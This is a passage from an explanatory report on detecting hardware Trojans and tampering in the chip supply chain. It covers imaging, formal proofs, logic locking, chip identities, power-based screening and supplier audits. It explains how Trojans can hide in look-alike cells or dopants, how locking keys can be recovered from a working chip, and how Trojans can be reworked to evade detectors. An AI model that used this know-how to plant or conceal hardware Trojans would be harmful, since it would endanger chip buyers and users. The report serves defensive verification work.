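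Microscope time is harder to reduce. Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At the same speed, imaging one layer of a single 100-square-millimetre chip would take about 156 days.

### Cells that look the same

Better images might have been enough to find the three missing changes. To test this, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the published pictures with a method that depends less on image quality (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026).

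The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For every cell type, their software took 50 examples, aligned them and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dirt rarely falls on the same spot in that many cells, so this removes most of the noise and leaves a clean reference pattern. They then scored the similarity of two patterns by dividing the number of vias that match by the total number of distinct vias. Identical patterns score 1, and two patterns with 16 distinct vias between them, of which 12 match, score 0.75.

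The software flags a cell when it fits another cell type's reference pattern clearly better than the pattern for the type named in the layout. A stray bright dot makes a cell fit every pattern slightly worse, so it seldom causes a false flag. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed.

| False flags for replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
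| Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 65 nm images contained bright artefacts that the software misidentified as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, because the older one works better on these images. Even for the 28 nm chip, the computing took only about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours for a person to check the reference patterns.

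But the 24 replaced cells were only the ones the red team happened to choose. Dorschel and colleagues then compared all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. They found pairs that are impossible or nearly impossible to tell apart in each of the four cell libraries. The 28 nm library has five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one each. The most similar pair in the 65 nm library scores 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output from the other.

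Cleaner pictures of the same kind would not help tell apart the cells in the identical pairs, because their via patterns are the same. Having people check the suspicious cells by eye would not help much either. The five pairs on the 28 nm chip include nine cell types, which account for about 9,600 of its cells, and a swap at any of these could go unnoticed.

The problem also seems to grow as circuits shrink. The average similarity between cells is 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm one. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue in newer processes, because denser circuits need more regular patterns. This is plausible, but they studied only one 28 nm library, and libraries differ. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found many similar cells but no identical patterns in a 55 nm library.

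The designer can deal with this before the chip is made by putting both members of each identical pair on the design software's list of cells it must not use. An attacker can still use those cells, but they will no longer resemble anything that belongs in the chip. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types from a 28 nm processor design. The circuit's area grew by 0.013 percent, its timing worsened by 0.047 percent and its power use rose by 0.022 percent.

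This measurement comes from one small processor core running at 50 MHz, and the overhead might be larger for a chip that has to run near the limit of its technology. Even an overhead many times larger would be small, however. The designer needs to analyze a library only once and can reuse the analysis for every chip made with it. A company commissioning a chip could therefore require the designer to screen the library and exclude identical pairs. The buyer of a chip that is already on the market can only ask whether the designer did so.

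### Changes in the doping

An attacker can insert a Trojan by changing only the dopants, which leaves all the shapes and vias where they were. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope or an ion beam could distinguish the types of dopant in a chip made for the experiment. Becker and colleagues had assumed that an inspector could not see such Trojans when they proposed them in 2013. The electron or ion beam leaves electric charge on the chip's surface, and regions with different dopants hold or lose that charge differently, which makes them look brighter or darker. Engineers who study failed chips had long used this effect, known as passive voltage contrast.

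Their experiment shows that the type of dopant is visible, but not that an inspector could see a small change in the amount. Imaging dopants across a whole chip is also much harder than on a test structure. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly to get images of uniform quality over an entire chip, so they left the technique out of their study. They recommend it as an additional check where the required assurance justifies the expense. The technique could in principle also distinguish some of the cells that look identical in ordinary images.

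### Newer chips

Karadağ and colleagues surveyed published work on reverse engineering chips and found that most of it deals with processes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. The processors in new servers and phones are made with much newer processes. Only four papers address FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin of silicon that came into production around 2012. None addresses gate-all-around transistors, which followed around 2022 and in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

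It counts peer-reviewed papers in English, and government laboratories and their contractors have little reason to publish what they can do. Practice appears to be ahead of the academic literature. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Varioscale and the defence contractor L3Harris, describes removing the layers of entire 10 nm chips. The engineers grind the silicon on the back to less than 5 micrometres and take images that show the position of the wells, the doped regions in which the transistors sit. A gas then etches away the remaining silicon, and an ion beam removes the layers above it one at a time while a sensor detects the ultraviolet light that marks the end of each layer.

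This is a substantial advance in preparing samples, but it isn't yet a comparison of a 10 nm chip with its layout. The gas destroys the FinFETs and leaves only the insulation around them, so an inspector looking for Trojans must examine the doping first. The wells are much larger than individual transistors, so seeing them does not reveal how each transistor is doped.

Saarinen (2025), in *Chip related security and availability*, is more pessimistic. He puts the state of the art at "40nm with luck" and considers AMD processors made at 14 nm to 3 nm well beyond reach, partly because they have too many transistors. But he is asking whether outsiders could work out what an unknown processor does, which is harder than checking each cell against a known layout. The 2023 trial had already done the easier task below 40 nm, with some misses. For processes newer than 28 nm, a buyer should ask a laboratory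 for a demonstration on a chip of the same generation before paying for an inspection.

Imaging time may be a bigger obstacle than image sharpness. Suppose that the finest features require pixels 1 nanometre across and that the microscope spends 2 microseconds on each pixel. One square millimetre of a single layer then has 10^12 pixels and takes about 23 days to image. The same layer of a 100-square-millimetre chip takes more than six years. Microscopes with many beams could be much faster. An inspector could also examine only the most important parts of the chip, such as the circuits that store cryptographic keys, but would need the designer's help to find them and would leave the rest of the chip unchecked.

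Inspectors also have to trace the chip's wiring. Image-recognition models trained on one chip often fail on the next, because materials, shapes and contrast vary, and companies seldom let researchers publish real images for training. *SAMSEM* (2026) adapts Segment Anything 2, Meta's general model for separating the objects in a picture, using wiring images from 14 chips for tuning and testing. A model that works on unfamiliar chips would avoid much of the retraining that each inspection now needs, but it can't correct for wires that the laboratory damaged during preparation.

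Equipment also limits these checks. Karadağ and colleagues report that the machines for preparing and imaging samples cost millions of dollars, and that the checks are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance. They also tried out the 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had published with their papers, and could reproduce the main results for only seven, so a buyer can't assume that a laboratory will be able to repeat a published result just because the software is available.

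### X-rays instead of destruction

If an inspector could see inside a chip without opening it, the buyer could check every unit and still use it, instead of testing only a sample. X-rays pass through silicon and metal, and computers can combine X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, as in a hospital CT scan.

The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images taken of a chip at the Swiss Light Source with a resolution of 4 nanometres. The chip was a commercial one made with a 7 nm process, according to *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024). The method, ptychography, moves the sample through the beam in tiny steps and computes the image from the overlapping patterns of scattered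 X-rays, because no available lens can focus X-rays finely enough.

The X-rays did not destroy the sample, but the researchers first had to cut it out of the chip. It was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the method is too slow to scan much more. Aidukas and colleagues recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a 4-nanometre cube, scanning one cubic micrometre takes about 19 minutes. A slice of chip with an area of one square millimetre and a thickness of 1 micrometre would take about 35 years.

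The institute has also developed a version for flat samples, called laminography, which doesn't require cutting out a piece. Its researchers used it to image a chip from a 16 nm process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, and they can zoom in on a chosen area. This is closer to what a buyer needs, at least for examining a small suspicious region, but it still requires a synchrotron.

Laboratory X-ray machines are much less sharp. Commercial ones typically resolve details between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, which is far too coarse for standard cells. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres at NIST with an X-ray source built into an electron microscope. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours. The same scan had taken about 240 hours with their previous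 detector, and they estimate that under two hours with the new one would have given comparable quality.

Imaging the six wiring layers in one square millimetre would take about three years at the speed they used, and around eight months at the faster speed. They also had to thin the chip from both sides and coat the back with platinum, so nobody could have put it back into a product. With further progress, X-rays may become practical for older chips within some years. Fonseca and colleagues write that the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging in-house at resolutions below 500 nanometres. Until that changes, the buyer has to destroy some chips to inspect them and infer from those whether the rest match the design, perhaps using power measurements to compare the two groups.

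### Getting hold of the layout

The cell-by-cell comparison requires the chip's layout or a substitute for it. A company that commissions its own chip can require the design house to hand over the layout file. The electricity company buys its processor from a catalogue and cannot demand the file, which the vendor has reason to withhold because it contains most of what a competitor would need to copy the chip.

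An inspector may not need the full layout to check a chip. Puschner and colleagues published their pictures with a set of reduced design files, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which contain only the area with the standard cells and show those cells as outlines. Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures and anonymised layout data to test how well their method finds replaced cells. A designer could give an inspector a similar file, with the position, outline and an anonymous type label for each cell but none of the wiring. The inspector could then check the cells, but not how they are connected. A designer who refuses to share such a file might accept an independent laboratory that works under a confidentiality agreement and reports only the result. The buyer would then depend on the laboratory's honesty, and should choose which chips are tested instead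 of leaving that to the laboratory.

The inspector should get the layout file directly from the designer, who should record its hash when approving it. If the file comes from the foundry, it may contain the same alterations as the chip, and the comparison won't reveal them. The inspector also needs a list of the foundry's legitimate changes, such as the dummy shapes that foundries routinely add to keep the layers flat. Without that list, the inspector has to investigate each of these differences.

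A buyer with no layout can compare chips with one another. This can expose a counterfeit or a change that affects only some units, but not a change in the masks, which will be in every chip. An older chip from before the suspected tampering would be a better reference, if the buyer has one and trusts it. For simpler and older designs, it is possible to recover the circuit from the chip without any reference. Someone would then have to work out what the circuit does, and Karadağ and colleagues describe the law on such work as unsettled.

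Even if a buyer has the complete layout file and the chip matches it perfectly, the buyer learns only that the foundry followed the file. A Trojan hidden in a licensed design block is part of the layout, so its cells will match the file and the inspector will see no discrepancy.

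## Checking the design and the identity of each chip

Finding a Trojan that was already in the layout requires examining the design files. The best time is before manufacture, when engineers can still correct the design without paying for new masks. The laboratory destroyed the chips it inspected, so the buyer also needs other evidence that the delivered chips match them.

### Reviewing licensed blocks

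Vendors of third-party IP usually supply a block with documentation and test benches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check its outputs. These test benches are unlikely to reveal a Trojan the vendor inserted, because a dishonest vendor would leave out any input that triggers it. The licensee should write its own tests and have an engineer read the RTL for anything the documentation doesn't explain, such as a comparison with an odd constant or a path from a secret key to an output.

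Before the sale, however, the vendor has reason to keep the RTL private, since anyone who can read it can copy it. The industry standard for encrypting designs, IEEE 1735, relies on a trusted maker of design tools, and researchers have found weaknesses in how commercial tools apply it. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a customer to check a block without seeing it. The vendor converts the design into a logical formula and scrambles it. The customer writes a second formula for the property it wants to check. Their computers then solve the combined problem under a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the answer. The method worked for 12 of the 13 designs tested.

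The protocol assumes that both sides follow the rules. A dishonest vendor could enter the formula for a clean design and deliver a different one, so the customer should repeat the check on the files it receives after paying.

### Simulating the design

Engineers can simulate the design in software and watch every internal signal. But like a test of the finished chip, a simulation covers only the inputs they try.

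In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) planted a Trojan in an S-box, the circuit that performs the substitution step of AES encryption. When the bytes DE, AD and BE arrive in a row, the Trojan leaks the secret key through a status-light output over eight clock cycles. Three random bytes match this trigger about once in 17 million attempts (2^24). A simulator that tried 10,000 bytes a second would take about half an hour on average to hit it, and a finished chip handling 100 million bytes a second would take less than a fifth of a second. With a 16-byte trigger, the same chip would need about 10^23 years, so random testing is practical only for short triggers.

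VeriChat, a chat assistant built on language models, ran open-source design tools on the S-box and found seven flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) that an S-box doesn't need. It then read the three-byte trigger from the code and wrote a test that sent those bytes, which made the key leak. Finally, it wrote a formal property, which the design violated.

This demonstration used one planted Trojan, so it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The Trojan was also badly disguised, with signals called "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt". A real attacker would choose less revealing names. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) describes a fairer way to test language models, which renames the variables and restructures the design first.

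### How often automated detection gets it wrong

A contest at the 2025 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design gives better figures. Cadence organised it and asked the teams to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists. The final test had 40 netlists with a Trojan and 20 without. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) uses the same test for LoRD, a program with hand-written rules for the ten types. One of these Trojans forces a reset when it receives the byte AA followed by 55. LoRD finds it by looking for a row of flip-flops that store the previous input and lead through a comparison circuit to a single flip-flop.

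| | LoRD | Top five teams, average | Language model (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged gates that belonged to the Trojan | 96.5% | 86.1% | 20.4% |
| Trojan gates that were flagged | 96.3% | 91.5% | 83.1% |
| Clean designs correctly cleared | 95% | 70% | not tested |

LoRD recognised all 40 infected designs and processed the whole set in under a minute. For a company that licenses many blocks, the false-alarm rate matters most, because nearly all the blocks will be clean. At the top teams' average rate, an engineer would have to investigate 15 false alarms for every 50 clean blocks. LoRD's rate would suggest two or three, but it is based on one error in 20 clean designs, so the true rate could plausibly be just over 20 percent.

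LoRD's biggest limitation is that its rules came from the published code of the ten Trojans it had to find. Some rules also depend on wire names. The result shows that a known Trojan remains recognisable after design tools have turned it into gates, but a new kind might not match any of the rules.

Attackers can also adapt to the detector. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes TrojanGYM, a system that keeps rewriting a Trojan until a detector misses it. Its Trojans escaped detection 83 percent of the time against detectors based on graph neural networks, which learn from the pattern of connections between gates. High scores on fixed public test sets mean little against such an attacker. This applies to the 97 percent success rate that TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* reports for a system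 from the University of Missouri. The survey also found no language-model tools dedicated to securing multi-chip packages, which are common in servers.

The electricity company buying a processor from a catalogue has no netlist to examine. *COVERT* (2026) proposes using a language model to write programs that provoke rare events inside such a processor, in the hope that one will trigger a Trojan. This makes more sense than running random programs, but it would still be unlikely to activate a Trojan that requires one particular 128-bit value.

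### Proving that a design is correct

Formal verification can cover every input. An engineer writes down a property, such as "the status light never reveals the key", and software tries to prove it. In the most common method, one formula, D, describes everything the circuit can do over a fixed number of clock cycles, and another, P, describes the property. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make

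D AND (NOT P)

true. If it finds some, they are a counterexample, an actual sequence of inputs that breaks the property. If none exist, the property holds for that number of cycles.

Because of the limit on cycles, a check can miss a Trojan that waits before acting. In a chip running at 100 MHz, a Trojan that counts to 2^32 first would act after about 43 seconds, far beyond a check covering the first 1,000 cycles. Engineers can remove the limit by using induction, which means proving that the property holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. The second step often fails unless somebody supplies extra facts about the circuit. *CIll* (2026) has a language model write these facts and applies the method to three small open processor cores. *Rtl2lean* (2026) instead translates RTL into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that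 a proof can cover inputs and running times of any length.

Larger designs can now be verified too. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves the correctness of a processor with any number of cores, which can execute instructions out of order to save time. The specification is a version of RISC-V, an open standard for what a processor's instructions do. The proofs, most of them written by AI agents, show that the processor can produce only sequences of requests and responses that the specification allows, for any program and any length of run.

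This kind of proof comes closest to showing that a chip does "nothing more" than expected, because any extra outgoing message would violate the theorem. But the theorem covers only what the model includes. Lee and Kang left out the design of the caches, the small fast memories near the cores, and their processor lacks some features of commercial ones, such as starting several instructions per cycle. The model also omits power use, radio emissions and exact timing, so the proof would not rule out a Trojan that leaked data through them.

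The specification can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, running on a model of a RISC-V machine. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and also a bug in the RISC-V model. A buyer faces a similar danger if the specification permits a backdoor. For example, a vendor might document a debugging command that reads all memory, and a proof would then confirm that the command works.

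### What proofs now cost

The xv6 proof runs to about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 lines for each line of code. Until recently, nearly nobody could have taken on a proof that long. AI agents wrote this one, and a small trusted program checked every step, so nobody had to read it. The researchers still had to plan the proof and help design its specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

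The same thing has happened with software on a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). This is evidence that writing proofs now takes less work, but because the proofs are about programs, they aren't evidence about the safety of any chip.

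*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a smaller but more direct example for hardware. Hickey directed a group of AI agents that designed and verified a RISC-V processor. The work took one person five weeks with consumer AI subscriptions, and the design went to a shared manufacturing run. Hickey reserved human attention for the designs and the statements to prove, and a buyer should do the same. A buyer can easily rerun the proof checker, but needs an expert to judge whether the theorem rules out the behaviour the buyer fears.

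These examples weaken a vendor's excuse that proof is too expensive, at least for small processors and for critical blocks such as the one that checks firmware signatures. The largest commercial processors are still far more complex than any of the designs in these examples.

### From the reviewed design to the layout

A proof about the RTL protects the buyer only if the layout implements that RTL. An outside design house could add a Trojan while producing the netlist. Engineers use equivalence checking to catch this, in which software proves that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs for the same inputs. Hickey used it for the last step before manufacture.

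The chip's owner should run this check itself on the files that come back from the design house, preferably with tools from a different supplier. It should pay particular attention to the test circuitry. The design house adds scan chains that were not in the RTL, and engineers usually switch them off for the comparison, so the check could miss a Trojan that works only in test mode. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told a NIST workshop that checks at the layout stage and after manufacture remain necessary whatever a company does earlier (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

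Anyone can do all this with an open design, not just the vendor's customers. They can read the RTL, repeat the proofs and publish what they find, so a small buyer can benefit from work it could never pay for. But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has checked the design, or that a given chip follows it. The buyer still needs a microscope inspection to confirm that the chip matches the design, which is easier if the layout is also public. Many "open" processors include closed parts, such as memory blocks and the foundry's standard cells, and the buyer should ask for a list of them.

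### Showing each manufacturer only part of the circuit

A designer can also make a Trojan harder to insert by limiting what any one company learns about the chip. In split manufacturing, one foundry typically makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the upper wiring. The first foundry then sees the cells but not all the connections between them, which, as Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia (2026) note in *CIPHR*, makes the design harder to piece together. This mainly hinders Trojans tailored to a particular design. It also requires a second foundry that can continue work on the first one's wafers, which few buyers could arrange.

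Locking keeps the work at one foundry but adds gates that depend on a secret key. The chip works properly only after someone loads the key, which happens after manufacture. Suppose the real circuit computes "a AND b". A locked version might compute

((a XOR k1) AND b) XOR k2

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. With the correct key, k1 = 0 and k2 = 0, the extra gates change nothing. Any other key gives wrong answers for some inputs.

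However, an attacker who has the locked circuit and a working chip can find the key by testing the chip with inputs for which the possible keys would produce different outputs.

| Key (k1, k2) | Output for a = 1, b = 1 | Output for a = 0, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1 for the first input, which eliminates the two middle keys, and 0 for the second, which leaves only the correct key. In a real attack, a SAT solver picks the inputs, and one well-chosen input can eliminate an enormous number of keys. Designers have since developed locks that resist this attack, but Dasgupta and colleagues report that other attacks broke these newer locks by analysing the circuit's structure or using machine learning.

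A stronger method, redaction, removes sensitive parts of the circuit and puts blank programmable logic in their place. The owner loads the missing function later, so the foundry never receives it. Large programmable blocks add a lot of area to the chip. Smaller ones add less, but an attacker can use the fixed wiring around them to identify which known design they came from. Dasgupta and colleagues propose randomising the wiring as well. They tested this against attackers who have only the design, and left out attacks that use a working chip because earlier work covers them.

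### When two companies cooperate

All these methods depend on the companies involved not sharing what they know. Rekhi and colleagues' NIST white paper on collusion examines what happens to a locked design when they do. A foundry has the locked layout and experience with designs from many customers, and a user has a working chip. Together they have both things that the attack above requires, and the attack is faster if they can also read the chip's internal state through its scan chains. An integrator, the company that combines the blocks, can help by showing how to divide the circuit into smaller problems. The paper gives its highest severity, 10, to collusion among the integrator, manufacturer, tester and user.

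Some insiders need no attack at all. The designer has the unlocked circuit, and whoever loads the keys can hand them over.

The foundry can buy any chip that is on general sale, so it doesn't need to collude with a user to get a working copy. Locking is therefore more promising for chips that never reach the open market, such as those in military equipment. Even for these chips, the owner should load the keys at a site that the foundry doesn't control and permanently disable the scan chains.

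The paper ranks the threats differently for Trojans, rating a designer working with an integrator as more dangerous than a designer working with a manufacturer. Whoever reviews a licensed block should therefore be independent of both the vendor and the integrator. Split manufacturing fails in a similar way if the two foundries exchange files. The split may achieve little if they belong to the same group, so a supplier audit should cover ownership.

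### Giving each chip an identity

A flawless design does not help a buyer who receives a different chip. A chip can prove its identity by signing messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

The first step is to create the key pair. A manufacturer can generate it on its own computers and load it into the chip, but somebody could then keep a copy. It is safer for the chip to generate the pair itself and never release the private key.

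A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids even storing the key by using tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes a version in which the chip contains many small memory cells that can settle at either 0 or 1. Small variations in doping determine which way each cell goes, so together they produce a pattern specific to that chip. Each bit takes as much circuitry as six simple logic gates. The designer can spread the cells across several blocks, which ties the identity to the whole chip instead of one part of it.

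Some cells are almost balanced and can produce a different bit from one reading to the next. Suppose the pattern has 128 bits and each has a 5 percent chance of flipping. An average reading would contain about six errors, and only about one in 700 would have none (0.95^128 ≈ 0.0014). Two different chips would differ in about 64 bits, so a rule that accepts up to 25 differences would almost never confuse two chips or reject a genuine one. A cryptographic key made from the pattern has to be exactly right, so the chip also needs error correction, which uses extra data saved when the pattern was first recorded.

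In that first recording, called enrolment, the manufacturer or the chip's owner reads the PUF's responses, or the public key, and enters them in a register. The enclave design uses an online register that also records each chip's keys and whether it is authorised for use. A foundry's extra chips won't be in the register, and if a recycler sells an old chip as new, its entry can show that it has already been in service. This works only if the foundry cannot add entries. The owner should control enrolment and compare the number of entries with the number of chips it ordered.

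### Checking the identity on delivery

When the chip arrives, the buyer can ask it for an attestation:

1. The buyer's computer sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware and signs the hash and the random number with its private key.
3. The buyer checks the signature with the public key, and checks the manufacturer's certificate for that key.
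4. The buyer compares the firmware hash with the published one, and the chip's identity with the register and the packing list.

The electricity company could do this for every processor in its servers without opening a package. It should repeat the check after installation, because someone could swap a chip on its way from the loading dock to the server room.

If all four steps succeed, the buyer knows that something with access to the right private key answered. This is good evidence against relabelled chips and crude copies, but it doesn't show that the circuit is free of malicious changes. A Trojan that entered through the masks was already in the chip at enrolment, so the infected chip has a genuine key and a valid entry in the register. A PUF doesn't change this, because an infected chip has its own unique pattern just as a clean one does. The Trojan could also interfere with the second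 step by making the chip report the hash of clean firmware while it runs something else.

An attacker can add an implant to the board without altering the genuine chip, which will still attest correctly. A counterfeit will also pass if it carries a private key that somebody copied during provisioning. A register of chip identities can expose these copies when the same identity appears in two places, but only if buyers report the identities of the chips they receive.

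### Comparing chips by their power use

Many simpler chips have no key, but the buyer can still compare the pattern of current they draw with that of known good chips, because the current changes with what a chip's circuits are doing. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* reports a trial of this approach.

The researchers recorded an Atmel XMEGA microcontroller while it performed AES encryption. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the unaltered chip and used 400 more to decide how unusual a recording must be to raise an alarm. They then loaded altered firmware onto the chip and recorded it again, 2,000 times with all four alterations together and 1,000 times with each one alone.

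| Alteration | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation if the first input byte has a certain value | 100% | 100% |
| One wrong bit in every output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Delay after the encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

The method missed the hidden command because nobody sent it during the recordings, and the method can reveal only what happens while the chip is running the test. The wrong bit was also hard to detect, but an ordinary test that compares the output with the known answer would catch it.

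Some of the other results are odd, and the network may have been responding partly to incidental differences between firmware builds or recording runs. A chip with an idle hidden command should raise alarms at the same rate as an unaltered chip, about 10 times in 1,000 recordings at the stricter setting. It raised none, and its recordings consistently looked more normal than those of the unaltered chip. The first byte has 256 possible values, so with random inputs the extra computation should have run in only about four of 1,000 recordings, but the network flagged all 1,000. The network also flagged the delay more reliably when it was the only alteration than when it was combined with three others.

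The trial also used only one chip, in one session. All the alterations were in firmware, including the one the researchers call a hardware Trojan. The trial therefore does not show that the method can distinguish a changed circuit from the ordinary variation between good chips. A buyer would need evidence of this before relying on the method to check incoming deliveries.

If the rates held for real deliveries, a laboratory would have to open far fewer chips to find altered ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 chips are altered. Screening at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 109 chips, nine of them altered, and the laboratory could open all 109. With random sampling, it would have to open about 2,600 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one altered chip.

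The buyer can get the known good chips from the laboratory. The laboratory can measure each sample's power use before opening it. If the silicon then matches the layout, those measurements can serve as the reference for the rest of the delivery. The buyer will need a new reference for every type of chip, and probably for every new firmware version.

### Markings, paperwork and chip-level records

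Most buyers still identify chips by the marking on the package and the distributor's documents. These checks are cheap and work for every kind of part. But markings can be false. Liu and colleagues cite the pagers that exploded in 2024, which were falsely labeled as products of the company Gold Apollo. Genuine paperwork can also accompany the wrong chips, because it usually describes a batch or a box rather than each chip.

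| Record | What it identifies | How it fails | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking on the package | A part type and often a batch | Counterfeiters can sand it off and print another | A quick check for careless fakes |
| Distributor's documents | An order or batch | Someone swaps the goods or forges a document | A company to hold responsible |
| Chain of custody with seals | A sealed box and its holders | Someone opens the box and reseals it, or was dishonest while holding it | Shows when and where a swap could have happened |
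| Register of chip identities | One chip | Someone steals a key or makes a false entry | Exposes swapped, surplus and reused chips |

A chain of custody is much stronger if each company that receives the chips reads their identities and signs for them, because a swap then shows up at the next handover. Some proposals keep the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes past entries very hard to change, but this doesn't ensure that the first entry was true.

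Chip-level records are still far from universal. Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues report that Matthew Areno of Intel used the NIST workshop to describe his company's Transparent Supply Chain initiative, which aims to give customers data on where components came from and whether they are intact. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that the industry association SEMI has a project on tracing chips from design to application.

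The electricity company can request attestation from its processor and management controller. Its temperature sensor and power controller probably can't provide any, so for those chips the company will have to rely on an authorised distributor, intact seals and sample testing.

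## Auditing the supplier

Tests of the electricity company's server can show that its firmware carries a valid signature, but not who has access to the signing key. To find that out, somebody has to visit the supplier, read its records and question its staff. The electricity company could probably negotiate such an audit with the firm that assembles its boards. The designer of its processor has many bigger customers and would probably refuse, so the company has to rely on existing certificates for the processor or join other buyers in a shared audit.

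### What the contract has to allow

An auditor sees only what the supplier agrees to show, so the buyer should settle the audit's terms before placing the order, while it still has something to bargain with. The contract should name the products, sites and period that the audit covers. Otherwise the supplier can show the auditor its best factory and make the chips in another. The auditor should first ask for a list of every manufacturing step, with the company responsible and the address where it is done. The auditor should then compare the list with shipping records and the codes printed on delivered chips.

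The contract should also settle these points:

- The auditor may read original records, watch work in progress and question staff without a manager present.
- The auditor chooses the samples.
- The supplier delivers documents and hardware by fixed deadlines, and a missed deadline counts as a finding.
- Subcontractors accept the same terms.
- The buyer gets the findings no later than the supplier does.

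A foundry may object that its records contain other customers' designs. As with layout files, an independent auditor could read the records in confidence and report only the findings.

### Who owns and controls the supplier

The auditor next asks for the shareholder register, the company's articles, voting agreements and major loan contracts, and traces control upwards to identifiable people, a state or a listed company with many small shareholders. Multiplying percentages can understate control. If a fund owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the supplier, the fund has only a 36 percent economic interest but can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A lender with the right to veto directors may have control without owning any shares.

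Buyers can judge the answers against the list in CSIS's *Criteria for Security and Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services*. Twenty-five experts from Asian, European and American companies and research centres drew it up in 2020 at the request of the US State Department. Besides ten political criteria about the supplier's home country, it has seven on business practice, which apply equally well to chipmakers. The table gives a rough judgment of how far public records can settle each of these seven for a supplier in a country with open company registers.

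| Business-practice criterion | Can public records settle it? | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership and governance are transparent and outsiders can verify them | Partly | Trust deeds, voting agreements, names of the people in control |
| 2. The company is publicly traded or must disclose information to regulators | Yes | Nothing more |
| 3. Financing is open, and procurement, investment and contracting follow best practice | Partly | Loan contracts, purchasing records |
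| 4. Accounts follow international standards | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts | Audited accounts of private companies in the group |
| 5. The company has a history of due diligence and ethical conduct, and respects others' intellectual property | Partly, from court and regulators' decisions | Confidential settlements, internal investigations |
| 6. Ownership is opaque, in state hands or open only to one country's nationals (less trustworthy) | Partly: open state ownership, but not disguised ownership | Agreements to hold shares on someone else's behalf |
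| 7. The company benefits from hidden or commercially unreasonable support, or from state action against competitors (less trustworthy) | Only for support that someone has disclosed | Terms of loans, land leases and tax agreements |

CSIS designed the criteria to rely mainly on public information, which keeps the assessment cheap but makes it least effective against suppliers that conceal information. The sixth criterion combines state ownership with untraceable private ownership, which a buyer should treat differently because a state-owned company can be completely open about its owner. The criteria also set no threshold for state ownership, which matters now that the US government has bought about 10 percent of Intel, in August 2025. Ownership can also cause a dispute between governments, as it did at the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, so the auditor should repeat this step whenever shares or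 directors change.

### Would an ownership audit have exposed Crypto AG?

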